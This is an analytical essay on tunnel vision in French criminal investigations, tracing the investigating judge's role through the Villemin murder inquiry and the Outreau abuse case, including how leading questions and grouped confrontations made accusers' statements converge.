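# Tunnel vision in single-investigator systems and the Outreau affair

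## The French investigating judge and the meaning of tunnel vision

Tunnel vision in a criminal investigation means fixing on one suspect or theory and filtering all later evidence through it. France's best-known case began in 2001 with an investigation into child abuse in Outreau, a town outside Boulogne-sur-Mer on the Channel coast. Seventeen adults stood trial in 2004. The court at Saint-Omer acquitted seven of them, and a court in Paris acquitted six more on appeal in December 2005. Twelve of those thirteen had spent a combined total of nearly twenty-six years in custody, and another suspect had died in prison before the trial. These figures come from the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006). The parliamentary inquiry heard 221 people and tried to explain how magistrates who had apparently followed the rules could reach such a result.

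The investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*) was at the centre of the affair. An investigating judge is independent, runs the inquiry in serious cases and must seek evidence both for and against the suspect. The same person gathers the evidence, weighs it and decides what to look for next.

Few French defendants ever meet an investigating judge. The parliamentary inquiry put the share at 5% of criminal cases, with prosecutors and police handling the rest. Measured by people, the share has barely changed since. In 2025, prosecutors brought proceedings against 664,768 people and sent 34,989 of them (5.3%) before an investigating judge, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Références statistiques Justice* (2026). The share of cases is lower, at 16,358 out of 587,239 in 2024 (2.8%) according to the previous edition (2025), because cases that reach an investigating judge tend to have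 more suspects. They are also the most serious cases. A judicial investigation, which this judge runs, is compulsory for a *crime*, which in French law means only the top class of offence, such as murder or rape, and optional for the class below.

### A serious case as the law stood in 2001

When the police received a report of rape in 2001, the public prosecutor, a magistrate who answers to the justice minister, directed the first inquiries. The police could hold a suspect for questioning, and the suspect could talk to a lawyer, but the lawyer could not see the file. Since rape is a *crime*, the prosecutor could not take the case straight to trial and had to ask an investigating judge to open a judicial investigation. A victim could also have an investigation opened by filing a complaint and joining the case as a civil party. Civil parties still started 28% of the investigations opened in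 2025, according to the Ministère de la Justice.

An investigating judge can act only on the prosecutor's written request, under Article 80 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, given in English in French Business Law's *The investigating judge*. If new facts turn up outside that request, the judge must pass them to the prosecutor, who chooses whether to widen the investigation. The idea behind this division of powers is two centuries old. Cambacérès, one of Napoleon's chief jurists, remarked that a prosecutor who could also investigate would be a petty tyrant, and the code of that period barred prosecutors from all investigative acts. French law took concentrated power seriously, but it guarded less against investigating judges coming to act as accusers than against prosecutors investigating.

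Once the request arrived, the judge could summon witnesses, order searches and phone taps, appoint experts and delegate work to the police. The judge could also hold a confrontation, a hearing at which a suspect and an accuser answer questions in each other's presence. The judge made someone a suspect in the full sense by placing them under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi renforçant la protection de la présomption d'innocence* (2000), the bill that became the law of 15 June 2000, gives the threshold as "indices graves ou concordants", meaning serious *or* consistent indications that the person had probably taken part.

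The French test requires indications that are strong "or" concordant, so agreement between several weak ones can be enough. A judge who has three accusers telling the same story has met the threshold, even if nobody has asked how their stories came to match. An English version of the code on the University of Nottingham's *Interrogatoire des témoins* page has "strong and concordant", which is a stricter test.

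The same law required the judge to hear the person first, with a lawyer who could read the file, and to use the milder status of assisted witness wherever it was sufficient. An assisted witness also had a lawyer with access to the file. The judge could seek to detain a suspect, or send one to trial, only if that suspect was under formal investigation. But that status also gave the suspect the right to request investigative acts, such as hearing another witness, appointing a second expert or holding a separate confrontation. The prosecutor and the civil party could make such requests too. The judge decided each request, and a party could appeal a refusal.

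The investigating judge had just lost one major power, the power to detain suspects. Until the law of 2000, the judge in charge of the inquiry also decided whether to lock the suspect up, as French practitioners recalled at a meeting held by Fair Trials (2022), a defendants' rights organisation. The law gave that decision to a new official, the custody judge (*juge des libertés et de la détention*). Investigating judges could still release a suspect or impose supervision on their own authority, but had to ask the custody judge for detention. Under Article 137-1, in French Business Law's translation, the request is a reasoned order sent with the case file. The custody judge then heard both sides and ruled. For a *crime*, detention could last a year, and the custody judge could extend it by six months at a time up to a total of two, three or four years, depending on the charges.

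Detention was meant to be a last resort. The judge had to find that nothing else would achieve an aim such as preserving evidence, stopping pressure on witnesses, preventing suspects from colluding with accomplices or ending an exceptional disturbance of public order. Some of these grounds depend on the investigator's theory. For example, there is a risk of two people colluding as accomplices only if both took part in the crime.

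Appeals against the decisions of the investigating judge and the custody judge went to the investigating chamber (*chambre de l'instruction*), a panel of the regional court of appeal. In theory, the chamber was a strong check on both judges. Article 201, in the version that French Business Law publishes, allows it to order any further investigation it thinks useful and to release a detained suspect, even if nobody has asked.

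When the judge considered the investigation complete, the parties had twenty days to make final requests. The judge then dismissed the case or sent the suspects to trial. For a *crime*, that meant the assize court (*cour d'assises*), where judges and jurors hear oral testimony in public. The investigating judge took no part in the trial. *Loi n° 2000-516 du 15 juin 2000* let the investigating judge refer suspects to the assize court directly, subject to appeal. It also gave anyone convicted there the right to a second trial before a different assize court, without which the convictions of six Outreau defendants would have stood.

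In 2001, a suspect's case went through a prosecutor, an investigating judge, a custody judge and an appeal panel before trial, and any of them could have slowed it or argued for stopping it. But they all worked mainly from one written file, and the investigating judge decided what went into it.

### Investigating "à charge et à décharge"

The investigating judge's central duty is to investigate *à charge et à décharge*, looking as hard for what points to innocence as for what points to guilt. The investigating judges' professional association used the phrase when it described the job to an Assemblée nationale inquiry in the 2025–26 session, along with the words independent and impartial.

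Critics consider the duty impossible to perform because nobody can be a detective and an impartial judge at once without a kind of schizophrenia. In practice, they argue, judges look for evidence of guilt. The witnesses before the Outreau inquiry included Mireille Delmas-Marty, a law professor who in 1990 had chaired the commission most often cited on the point. Several witnesses wanted to abolish the office because they thought the two roles were incompatible.

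The inquiry's rapporteur, Philippe Houillon, replied that investigating judges could not be building cases only for the prosecution, since 8,294 of the 34,839 cases they finished in 2003 ended in dismissal. More recent figures seem to support his argument more strongly. The Ministère de la Justice reports that 49% of the cases closed in 2025 ended in dismissal, as did the proceedings against 27% of the individual suspects.

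This is decent evidence that investigating judges let people go, but weaker evidence about how they search. A dismissal can mean that the judge looked for exculpatory facts and found them, but it can equally mean that nobody identified the culprit, that the time limit for prosecution had passed, or that the complaint did not describe an offence. The figures also don't measure how thoroughly judges looked for evidence of innocence in the other half of the cases, which went to trial. Houillon's report defends the institution, but its chapter on the Outreau investigation is titled "Une instruction univoque" (a one-way investigation).

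The duty has another weakness, which has little to do with any judge's character. The judge must search for evidence against a belief while still holding it, and may sincerely think the search is complete because they see nothing left to find.

### Tunnel vision, confirmation bias, anchoring and bad faith

*The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (Findley and Scott, 2006), an influential paper by two law teachers at the University of Wisconsin, starts from the 170 or more people whom DNA tests had cleared after conviction in the previous fifteen years. The immediate causes of these wrongful convictions included mistaken eyewitnesses, false confessions, bad forensic work, jailhouse informers, poor defence lawyers and misconduct, but almost every case also involved tunnel vision. Findley has described tunnel vision as a habit that investigators, prosecutors, judges and defence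 lawyers share. They settle on a conclusion and then "filter all evidence in a case through the lens provided by that ..." (quoted on a University of Wisconsin page).

On this account, tunnel vision is something that happens to a case, and confirmation bias helps produce it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. The Wrongful Convictions Blog's *The Dangers of Tunnel Vision* (2012) reports that Findley ranks it first among several distortions of thought. Anchoring is narrower than confirmation bias and refers to the pull of a first value or claim on later judgements, even when that value or claim carries no information. If a caller guesses wildly that there were six attackers, a detective who knows it was a guess may still end up with a higher estimate than one who never heard it.

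The strength of one investigator's confirmation bias does not by itself determine how badly a case goes wrong. A detective with a strong bias does little harm if a colleague checks the alibi anyway. A case can also go badly wrong when everybody in it is only slightly biased, if each official starts from a file already shaped by the previous official's bias.

Tunnel vision also differs from bad faith. An investigator acting in bad faith hides a witness statement because they know it would help the suspect, while one with tunnel vision leaves it in the file but disregards it, honestly believing that the witness was confused. The suspect may be no better off in the second case, but the remedies differ. The threat of punishment can deter deliberate concealment, but it does very little to deter an investigator who believes the work is sound.

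Findley and Scott sort the causes of tunnel vision into three groups. Cognitive causes are distortions in thinking that make it hard for people in any setting to keep an open mind. Institutional causes are pressures that come with a role and push its holder to pursue one suspect too soon or too zealously. Workload is a plausible French example. In 2002 France had 562 investigating judges and around 60,000 open investigations, more than a hundred for each judge, which gave judges a strong reason not to reopen settled questions. Normative causes are rules or training that explicitly call for tunnel vision, as when a reviewing court must presume that the first decision was right.

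Findley and Scott's account makes it hard to see the investigating judge as the whole problem, because the institutional pressures they describe are those of the American adversary system. In that system, prosecution and defence each prepare a case and argue it before a neutral judge. Findley and Scott found that the contest itself can worsen natural biases, because people whose role is to win grow attached to their side of the story.

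### How a theory shapes a file

In an invented case, a fire destroys a furniture warehouse one night. The investigator first meets a neighbour, who mentions that the owner is in debt. Insurance fraud would explain the fire, and it is a sensible place to start.

The investigator orders the owner's bank records and phone data. Nobody tests the wiring or looks for the employee whom the owner sacked in the spring, because neither would help to establish insurance fraud. The bank records show debts, as the neighbour said. Firefighters recall that the owner stood watching calmly. The investigator takes this as a sign that the owner knew the fire was coming, but would also have dismissed tears as acting. A night watchman from across the road remembers seeing a fairly tall man in the dark. When asked whether it could have been the owner, he supposes that it could. In the typed statement, he saw a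 tall man who resembled the owner.

The file now contains a motive, a suspicious manner and something close to an identification. An honest second official who reads it will find it persuasive, and cannot tell from it that a test was never ordered or that a question led the witness from describing a tall man to suggesting he was the owner. The owner may well be guilty, but the file would look much the same if he were not, so it is poor evidence of his guilt or innocence.

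Now add a person whose job is to get the owner off. That person wants the wiring tested, precisely because the investigator does not care about it. That person asks the watchman whether the man could have been the sacked employee, and makes sure that the question appears in the statement next to the answer. (The law of 2000 did at least require written records of questioning to include the questions.)

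In 2001, a French suspect's lawyer had some of these powers. The lawyer could read the file, attend the judge's questioning of the suspect, and request the wiring test, though the judge could refuse. The defence had no investigation of its own, and nobody outside the inquiry ruled on its requests before an appeal, so it had to persuade the judge who had formed the theory that it needed testing.

An opposing party may guard against a lone investigator's tunnel vision by having a motive to doubt, searching separately for evidence, questioning witnesses directly, or keeping a second record of what they told the investigator. An institution could provide any of these without the others, so it matters which of them reduces tunnel vision. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry objected that where the defence must find its own evidence, poor defendants will struggle to pay for the search. If the defence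 cannot afford to have evidence tested, the file stays as the investigator wrote it.

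## The Villemin affair, 1984 to 2026

On 16 October 1984, someone took four-year-old Grégory Villemin from outside his home in Lépanges, a village in the Vosges hills of eastern France. Searchers found him dead that evening in the river Vologne, bound with cord. The case went to Jean-Michel Lambert, who was 32 and, according to The National's *Ex-judge in unsolved 1984 French toddler murder case found dead*, the only investigating judge in the district. Like other investigating judges before the law of 2000, he could also jail suspects himself. Within nine months Lambert had charged two people with the murder, first a cousin of the boy's father and then the boy's mother. No court convicted either of them, and the murder remains unsolved.

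### The letters and the autopsy

An anonymous caller and letter-writer had been threatening the family for several years. The Villemins called this person the *corbeau* (crow), after a 1943 film about poison-pen letters. The Los Angeles Times' *The Long Shadow of ‘The Crow’* (1993) reports hundreds of letters and calls, while Crime Magazine mentions a series of calls and only four letters, starting in April 1981. The main target was the boy's father, Jean-Marie Villemin, who had recently become a factory foreman. On the day of the murder, a caller told the boy's uncle that he had put the child in the river. A letter posted in Lépanges arrived the next morning, telling Jean-Marie that his money could not bring back his son. Whoever posted it knew about the killing before anyone had found the body, so identifying the handwriting looked like the quickest way to find the killer.

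The physical evidence was compromised early. Witnesses at a trial in 1993 said that Lambert had stopped the pathologists from taking enough samples at the autopsy. A few days after the murder, gendarmes (the soldiers who police rural France) found a syringe and an empty insulin vial near the riverbank. The pathologists said an insulin injection could have made the boy unconscious and left no trace except perhaps a needle mark, which none of them had looked for. The experts also disagreed about whether he had drowned in the river or in tap water, because the water in his lungs contained none of the microscopic organisms normally found in river water. If he drowned in tap water, the killer had probably needed a house and time alone with him, which would have changed the list of plausible suspects.

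### Murielle Bolle's statement

The gendarmes came to suspect Bernard Laroche, a cousin of Jean-Marie and, like him, a foreman. Handwriting experts thought his writing resembled the *corbeau*'s. But the way the gendarmes presented the material had apparently influenced the experts, according to *En famille*, a review in the London Review of Books of Charles Penwarden's book on the case.

The main evidence against Laroche came from his sister-in-law, Murielle Bolle, who was 15. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n°181 du 19 février 2019 (18-83.360)* (2019), a ruling by France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, gives the times of her questioning. On 31 October and 1 November she told gendarmes that she had taken the school bus on the day of the murder and found Laroche already at her aunt's house. Laroche had said she was there before him. The bus driver and one schoolgirl said Bolle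 had not been on the bus, while another schoolgirl, her friend and relative, said they had sat together.

The gendarmes questioned Bolle again from 9.30 on 2 November. She admitted lying about what the bus driver looked like. She now said that Laroche had picked her up from school by car, with his small son, and had stopped in Lépanges. He had come back after two minutes with a boy she did not know. In another village he had got out with the boy and returned alone.

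At 14.10, after a break, the gendarmes asked her only whether the child matched the portrait in the next day's press. She replied that he matched the photograph of Grégory. Five minutes later they placed her in police custody, backdated to 13.30, and the next morning they extended it by a day. Nobody told her that she could stay silent or informed her family, and she had no lawyer; the law in 1984 did not require any of these safeguards.

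Lambert had good reason to take Bolle's account seriously. It fitted what the bus driver had said, and appeal judges later observed that it contained facts new to the investigators. But she tied it to Grégory in answer to a question that supplied the photograph, more than two weeks after the newspapers had printed it. And before she retraced Laroche's route for the gendarmes, one of them drew her a sketch map, so nobody could tell afterwards how much of the route came from her memory.

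On 5 November Lambert charged Laroche with murder and jailed him the same day. Bolle went home to her family and within days withdrew her statement, saying that the gendarmes had forced it out of her. The head of the gendarmerie denied this, but he had missed the start of the interrogation. Bolle has said ever since that she took the bus.

She made the accusation while gendarmes held her and withdrew it while living among the accused man's relatives, so pressure could have produced either version. Lambert could have tested the first version by questioning her himself before she went home. According to a news text in the CIMPLE database, he waited several days to question her and then leaked her answers to the press.

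### The release and killing of Laroche

Laroche left prison on 4 February 1985, with the witness gone and the handwriting evidence in doubt. His workmates had signed a petition for him, and officials began preparing to withdraw the charge. Lambert transferred the inquiry from the gendarmes to their rivals, the national police.

By then most of the evidence against Laroche was public. The London Review of Books piece describes a judge who talked too much and let everyone working for him gossip. Reporters brought Jean-Marie Villemin new rumours every day, and he came to believe that the authorities were covering up Laroche's guilt. He bought a gun and told a *Paris-Match* journalist what he was planning. On 29 March 1985 he shot Laroche dead outside his home.

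French courts cannot prosecute the dead, so the killing also ended any chance of a verdict on Laroche, who was legally innocent when he died.

### The case against the mother

The police had meanwhile turned to Christine Villemin, Grégory's mother. Four of her colleagues at the textile mill said they had seen her posting a letter in Lépanges around the time the boy disappeared. She said they had the wrong day. Police found string in the family's attic similar to the cord on the body. Her phone bills were high when the *corbeau* was most active, and she could have been alone when many of the calls were made. She had told the police she was ironing and listening to the radio when her son vanished, but could not remember what the programme was about. Four handwriting experts attributed the last letter to her, and a fifth was unsure.

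Bolle's statement, if true, was nearly enough to decide the case, whereas most of the evidence against Christine Villemin showed only that she could have done it. People often forget what was on the radio, and a family receiving anonymous threats has other reasons to be on the phone. If her colleagues had the right day, she had posted a letter, but they could not know which one. The handwriting was the strongest evidence against her, but experts had already linked the *corbeau*'s writing to somebody else. Investigators suggested as a motive that she felt trapped in her husband's family and that her son symbolized her imprisonment.

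This was an unusual kind of tunnel vision, because Lambert did change his mind. Christine Villemin compared him to a sponge and said the last person he had consulted always impressed him most. He even asked people he was questioning whom he should arrest. But he changed theories when he changed police forces, and each force looked for evidence against its own suspect. Nobody was responsible for comparing the two theories and checking whether the second could explain the evidence for the first.

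Lambert defended the early investigation in court in 1993, and wrote in his memoir, *The Little Judge*, that he was still convinced the mother was guilty, although the courts had dismissed the case against her. In mitigation, he was inexperienced and had no colleague of his own rank in the district, and reporters outnumbered the fifty gendarmes on the case. The Paris court of appeal held in 1999 that nobody could call the arrest of Laroche unjustified at the time, given what Bolle had said. That is a fair defence of the arrest, but not of the autopsy, the leaks or the second charge.

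### Eight years of correction

Christine Villemin was six months pregnant when she went to prison on 5 July 1985. Ten days later, the appeal court ordered her release because it saw no convincing motive, but it added that she had had time to kill her son and that numerous clues pointed to her guilt. She went home still charged with his murder and stayed under suspicion for more than seven years. In the Outreau case, by contrast, the investigating chamber left suspects in custody for years.

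In March 1987 the Cour de cassation moved the case from Nancy to Dijon, where the appeal chamber assigned a new inquiry to Maurice Simon, one of its presidents. Simon was careful and said little, and he went back to questions the first inquiry had neglected, such as the time of death, the syringe and some tyre marks.

Simon also had a theory, which became known long after he died. In January 2016 his son gave the courts five private notebooks covering June 1987 to January 1990. In them Simon called the Bolles "voyous" (thugs) and wrote that political interests did not want the real culprits exposed, because the culprits were Laroche and people around him. Bolle asked the courts to annul everything Simon had done.

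The Cour de cassation refused in 2019. It held that a judge's private thoughts are not bias unless they show in the judge's words or actions. It pointed out that Simon had questioned Bolle in October 1987 with an open mind and had never taken any measure against her. The hostile entries she cited dated from at least eleven months after that hearing.

This is reasonable as law, since otherwise any judge who kept a diary would be at risk. But it is a weak way to detect tunnel vision, because the record of a hearing does not show the questions the judge never thought to ask.

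The structure in Dijon protected against tunnel vision more than Simon's temperament did because, for once, the person who had done most of the investigating did not decide the case. Illness forced Simon to hand over in 1990, and he did not sit on the panel that ruled. On 3 February 1993 that panel dismissed the case against Christine Villemin in a 93-page decision that weighed the evidence for and against.

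In November 1993 Jean-Marie Villemin went on trial in Dijon for killing Laroche, which he admitted. The presiding judge, Olivier Ruyssen, used the trial to examine the whole affair. He called witnesses who contradicted each other to the stand together, and let lawyers for both families, the jurors and even the defendant ask questions. This was the first time in nine years that a court had tested the evidence in public, and much of what is known about the failures of the first inquiry comes from the trial. The Independent reported that the jury sentenced Jean-Marie Villemin to five years, one of them suspended.

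Laroche's widow and her family also sued the State. The Paris court of appeal rejected their claim in 1999. It accepted lapses, such as the investigating judge's failure to confirm in writing an authorisation he had given the gendarmes orally. But it held that the State was liable only for malice, abnormally deficient conduct or an error so gross that no normally conscientious magistrate would have made it. The full court of the Cour de cassation (2001) overturned that decision and redefined serious fault as any shortcoming, shown by one act or a series of acts, that reveals the justice system's inability to carry out its mission.

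The new test can cover an inquiry in which a series of smaller mistakes led to disaster, while the old one mostly required a bad magistrate. The new test therefore fits what happened to Laroche better. The court did not itself find the State liable, and sent the family's claim to Versailles for a new hearing. In 2004 Grégory's parents won €35,000 each for miscarriage of justice, according to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France.

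### The reopened case

The Dijon court reopened the investigation in 2000, closed it in 2001 and reopened it again in 2008 to look for DNA on the cords, the letters and later the boy's clothes. The tests identified nobody. In June 2017 investigators arrested Grégory's great-aunt, Jacqueline Jacob, and her husband, and a judge placed both under formal investigation for kidnapping leading to death, as Mediapart's *Elderly French couple under investigation over 1984 child murder* reported. Bolle was also arrested and placed under formal investigation later that month. Lambert died in July in what DW's *Ex-judge in French child murder case found dead* (2017) reported as an apparent suicide. In a farewell letter to a local newspaper, he wrote of the pressure the reopening had put on him.

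The courts then undid much of the new work and some of the old on procedural grounds. In 2018 judges annulled the Jacobs' formal investigation for procedural errors. That November the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck down the rules under which gendarmes had held Bolle in 1984. In January 2020 the Paris court of appeal removed what she had said in custody from the file but kept her earlier statements. Her account of the car journey therefore survives, because the timetable in the 2019 ruling shows that she gave it as a witness before 13.30. She identified the boy as Grégory at 14.10, within the backdated custody. The gendarmes had followed the rules of their day, but if Bolle had had a lawyer with her in 1984, later courts might have had a statement they could use.

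In 2025 the Dijon investigating chamber ordered that Jacob be questioned again, although the public prosecutor thought the evidence insufficient, according to Particle.news' *Dijon Court Orders Interrogation of Grégory Villemin's Great-Aunt*. On 24 October a judge placed her, at 81, under formal investigation for criminal conspiracy but did not detain her or restrict her movements. Particle.news' *Grégory Case* lists the main evidence as handwriting comparisons from 2017 and stylometric studies from 2021 to 2023, which compared habits of wording and style. These attributed several letters from 1983 to her and strongly supported her authorship of the letter posted on the day of the murder. Jacob told the judge that she had never written to or telephoned anyone, Particle.news reported.

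Four experts had earlier attributed the same letter to Christine Villemin. Unless the two women wrote it together, which nobody has suggested, at least one of these attributions is wrong, and both may be. Stylometry may be more reliable than handwriting comparison, but given the record of expert opinion in this case, investigators should have much more than a match before accusing anyone.

Jacob will not be tried on that evidence unless a higher court intervenes. RTL's *Affaire Grégory* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 the Dijon chamber held that the acts alleged against her were time-barred. The decision invalidated her formal investigation, according to Linternaute's *Affaire Grégory* (2026), but the search for whoever killed Grégory continued. The chamber's rulings can be appealed to the Cour de cassation, as happened in Bolle's case. Jacob and everyone else investigators have suspected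 of the murder are innocent in law.

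## How the Outreau case was built, 2001–2003

Unlike the Villemin inquiry, the Outreau investigation began with two suspects who were certainly guilty. Thierry Delay and his wife, Myriam Badaoui, had been raping and beating their four sons in a council flat on the Tour du Renard estate. The case went wrong when the investigating judge tried to find out who else had taken part.

### The crimes in the Delay flat

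Social workers had followed the family since 1992. In February 2000 Badaoui told a children's judge that her husband was violent and asked for her three younger sons to go into foster care, where the eldest already was. The boys still went home at weekends. Late that year they told their foster mothers that their parents were sexually abusing them, and by 18 December they were also talking about money and about other adults, most of them apparently from the same building. Police interviewed the boys in January 2001. The three eldest repeated the accusations against their parents and gave the first names of some of the other adults: David, Aurélie, Thierry and a disabled man called Jean-Marc.

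On 20 February police arrested the parents and seized more than 300 video cassettes from the flat, over half of them pornographic. Hospital records showed that one boy had been admitted eleven times and another nine, for complaints that included bleeding. Two days later the couple appeared before Fabrice Burgaud, an investigating judge at Boulogne-sur-Mer. Delay denied everything, but Badaoui admitted abusing her sons and said that her husband had raped them. Both went to prison that day.

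Investigators never found much more physical evidence than this, and all of it concerned the Delays' household. They found no film of the abuse, no camera and no trace of the money. As the Assemblée nationale inquiry pointed out, the case against everybody else consisted of what the children and a few adults said.

Burgaud had left the magistrates' school in September 2000 and taken over an office that had been vacant for months. He was 28 when he received the case, according to The Irish Times' *Judge defends his role in 'judicial disaster' of paedophilia case*. The only other investigating judge at Boulogne had also come straight from the school.

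### From two couples to seventeen defendants

The second couple were neighbours, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque. They admitted taking part in the abuse, and a court later convicted them along with the Delays. Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque became the three adult accusers on whom most of the case depended.

According to a timeline in Marlowe's *Rough justice and shattered lives*, police arrested seven neighbours in the spring of 2001. They arrested six more people in November, whom the press called "the notables". These included Dominique Wiel, a priest who lived next door to the Delays, and Alain Marécaux, a court bailiff. Police also arrested Marécaux's wife, Odile, and Pierre Martel, a taxi driver who had driven Badaoui. Others came into the case in early 2002, among them Karine Duchochois, the only one of the thirteen people finally acquitted who never went to prison. In all, eighteen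 people were put under formal investigation. One of them, François Mourmand, died in custody on 9 June 2002, which left seventeen to stand trial.

By the summer of 2001 the investigators had a theory of an organised network. On 26 June the public prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, wrote to his superiors that it was "avéré" (known for a fact) that adults were profiting from child pornography, which they sold through a shop in Boulogne and similar businesses in Belgium. The file contained no proof of this, then or later. For the theory to be true, somebody had to run the business and somebody else had to drive the children to Belgium. Martel's lawyer thought his client had become a suspect because the theory needed a driver and hardly anyone else in the case had a car.

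The supposed head of the network was first named in the file on 27 August 2001. Burgaud asked Badaoui, whose lawyer was absent, where in Belgium her sons had gone. The written record shows a 33-line answer with no further questions. In it she says that the owner of the place "s'appelle bien Daniel Legrand" (is indeed called Daniel Legrand), which sounds as if she is confirming a name someone else has just mentioned. She did not know anyone called Daniel Legrand. Houillon, the inquiry's rapporteur, suggested that Burgaud might have said the name first and left his question out of the record. Burgaud denied it and said Badaoui had earlier spoken of a "Dada" or "Dany". According to Marlowe, child witnesses had talked about "Dany le grand" (tall Dany), and Burgaud arrested a father and son in the area, both called Daniel Legrand. The two explanations could both be true if somebody turned the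 nickname into a surname and Badaoui then agreed to it.

During the same interview, Badaoui admitted that she had once made one of her sons falsely accuse a man of rape to protect her husband. So on the day his main witness gave him a new false accusation, Burgaud also learned that she had organised one before.

The elder Legrand was a metalworker who earned 8,000 francs a month (about €1,200). Police arrested him at dawn on 14 November, after he had spent the night in his car. He allegedly ran a sex shop in Belgium and rented a farm there. Police looked for a lease, a deed or a tax bill and found none.

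### Grouped confrontations

Burgaud held seventeen confrontations, and in fourteen of them the three accusers were in the room together. These fourteen always followed the same order. Burgaud reminded Badaoui of her earlier statements and had her confirm them. The suspect denied them. Burgaud then turned to Grenon and then Delplanque, who usually agreed with Badaoui in vaguer terms. He generally finished by asking the suspect how three people could give such precise and matching accounts when they were in three different prisons and could not have colluded.

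The confrontation with Thierry Dausque, who had no lawyer with him, shows how the accounts came to match. Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque answered in turn, within hearing of one another. Badaoui said Dausque had taken part in 1998, well before Christmas. Grenon said 1998, before December, perhaps October or November. Delplanque said 1998 but could not be more exact. Badaoui said Dausque always wore a tracksuit, and named the make of his trainers. Grenon said he often wore a tracksuit, and Delplanque agreed.

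Holding the accusers in separate prisons would have stopped them from talking to each other, but they could also learn each other's statements from the file, the judge's questions or sitting in the same room. In any case, a judge had ordered Grenon's release in August 2001, five months before Burgaud put his question to Dausque.

Burgaud told the inquiry that he had hesitated for a long time before choosing group confrontations. He had already questioned everyone separately and thought that a group would let people challenge each other. Houillon accepted the practical argument that separate confrontations would have meant almost fifty hearings and longer detention for the suspects. But the lawyers for five suspects made at least ten requests in total for separate confrontations, and Burgaud and his successor refused them all. A few separate hearings would have shown whether Grenon and Delplanque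 could describe a suspect without hearing Badaoui first.

### How much three matching statements prove

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it matters whether the accusers were independent. The calculation starts with the odds that a person is guilty before anyone accuses them. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the person is guilty divided by the probability if they are innocent.

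Suppose that the odds against a particular neighbour start at 1 to 20, a probability just under 5%. Suppose also that each accuser is five times as likely to name a guilty neighbour as an innocent one. These figures are invented, but they are not unkind to the accusers. If three people accuse the neighbour independently, the odds become

1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6.25,

or 6.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. "Independently" means that, for a guilty neighbour or an innocent one, hearing the first accusation would not help anyone to predict the second.

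Now suppose that the second and third accusers simply repeat the first. They would say the same thing whether the neighbour was guilty or innocent, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1:

1/20 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25,

or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. The file would contain three matching statements either way.

Real witnesses are usually only partly independent. If the second and third accusers know a little themselves but mostly follow the first, their ratios might be 1.5 each, and the probability that the neighbour is guilty comes to 36%. Even 86% would leave about one chance in seven that the neighbour was innocent. When Burgaud asked suspects to explain the agreement, he was treating the statements as independent, but he needed to find out whether they were. The "serious or consistent" threshold for formal investigation made this mistake easier to make.

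### Questions that supplied the answer

Burgaud's questions to individual witnesses also made their accounts more alike. On 5 October 2001 he asked Delplanque why he had not named Daniel Legrand and Alain Marécaux. Delplanque said he did not know them. Burgaud asked whether he was afraid of them, and then whether they had threatened him. Delplanque said no both times. Later in the interview Burgaud asked whether he was quite certain that Marécaux had not raped the children, and Delplanque replied that he had not dared to say so. He soon accused both Legrands as well.

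In the same interview, Burgaud named sixteen other adults and told Delplanque the investigation had shown that they took part. Delplanque confirmed many of the names and added details. None of the sixteen was under formal investigation, and the inquiry could not find out what evidence Burgaud meant.

In June 2001 Grenon said that three men she had never seen before had come to her home and threatened her. She said they were 30 or 40 years old, seemed to be of mixed race and were not from the neighbourhood. In September Burgaud began an interview by asking whether Daniel Legrand was the person who had threatened her. She said she knew nobody of that name, but by the end of the interview she was saying that Legrand had threatened her and organised everything. Burgaud did not ask how this fitted with her earlier account of three strangers.

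The accusers sometimes resisted. In January 2002 Grenon withdrew her accusation against Martel, but when Burgaud pressed her, she repeated it in tears. Burgaud also pressed Delplanque and the younger Legrand that day, but both refused to accuse Martel. A month later Delplanque cleared Duchochois, then accused her again after Burgaud read his old statement back to him. When asked why he kept changing his story, Delplanque said he was fed up.

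As early as June 2001, Badaoui complained about the pressure in a letter to Burgaud, writing that the more she told the truth, the more he wanted her to lie. She was a practised liar and may have been trying to manipulate him. Her lawyer, who took over the case that summer, also said she had made it clear to Badaoui from the start that naming people would not get her out of prison. But a judge who receives such a letter from his main witness should at least start asking her more open questions.

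Burgaud also controlled the written record, because he dictated the questions and answers to his clerk. Duchochois and her lawyer said they had heard Badaoui date the abuse to November and December 1999, after Duchochois had left Outreau, but only the year appears in the record. The lawyer protested in writing the next day, and Burgaud replied that nobody else had heard those words. Houillon could not establish who was right, because there was no recording.

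### Albums, alibis and a beard

Police normally mix photographs of suspects with photographs of strangers, so a witness who is guessing will sometimes choose a stranger. The first albums that police showed the Delay boys contained only people whom somebody had already accused, so almost any choice would incriminate someone. Didier Wallet, a police captain with twenty years' service, told the inquiry that he knew this was not normal practice but that Burgaud had instructed him to do it. Badaoui saw photographs of Odile Marécaux and three women who lived on or near Badaoui's own estate. She then described Marécaux's blonde highlights and black suit. Marécaux had blonde highlights and a black jacket in the photograph, but dated pictures from the time of the alleged crimes showed her without highlights.

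One identification was demonstrably wrong. The eldest Delay boy picked out Martel's son from an album of children, but both of Martel's children were over twenty. The same boy gave the only precise date in the case against Martel, Mother's Day 2000, which Martel had spent at a golf competition. His lawyer, not the judge, asked for the alibi to be checked. Police confirmed it in the summer of 2002, but Martel still went to trial.

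The elder Legrand had a large cyst that disfigured his face until surgeons removed it in October 1998. Badaoui had accused him of abusing the boys in 1996 and again from 1998, but when his lawyer asked the three accusers whether they remembered anything unusual about his face, none did. In June 2002 the judge, Burgaud, put new dates to Badaoui that removed much of this difficulty. In his chronology, Legrand had come in 1996 and then not again until after the operation. She agreed, but when he asked if she knew that Legrand had stayed away because of a cyst, she said that she did not.

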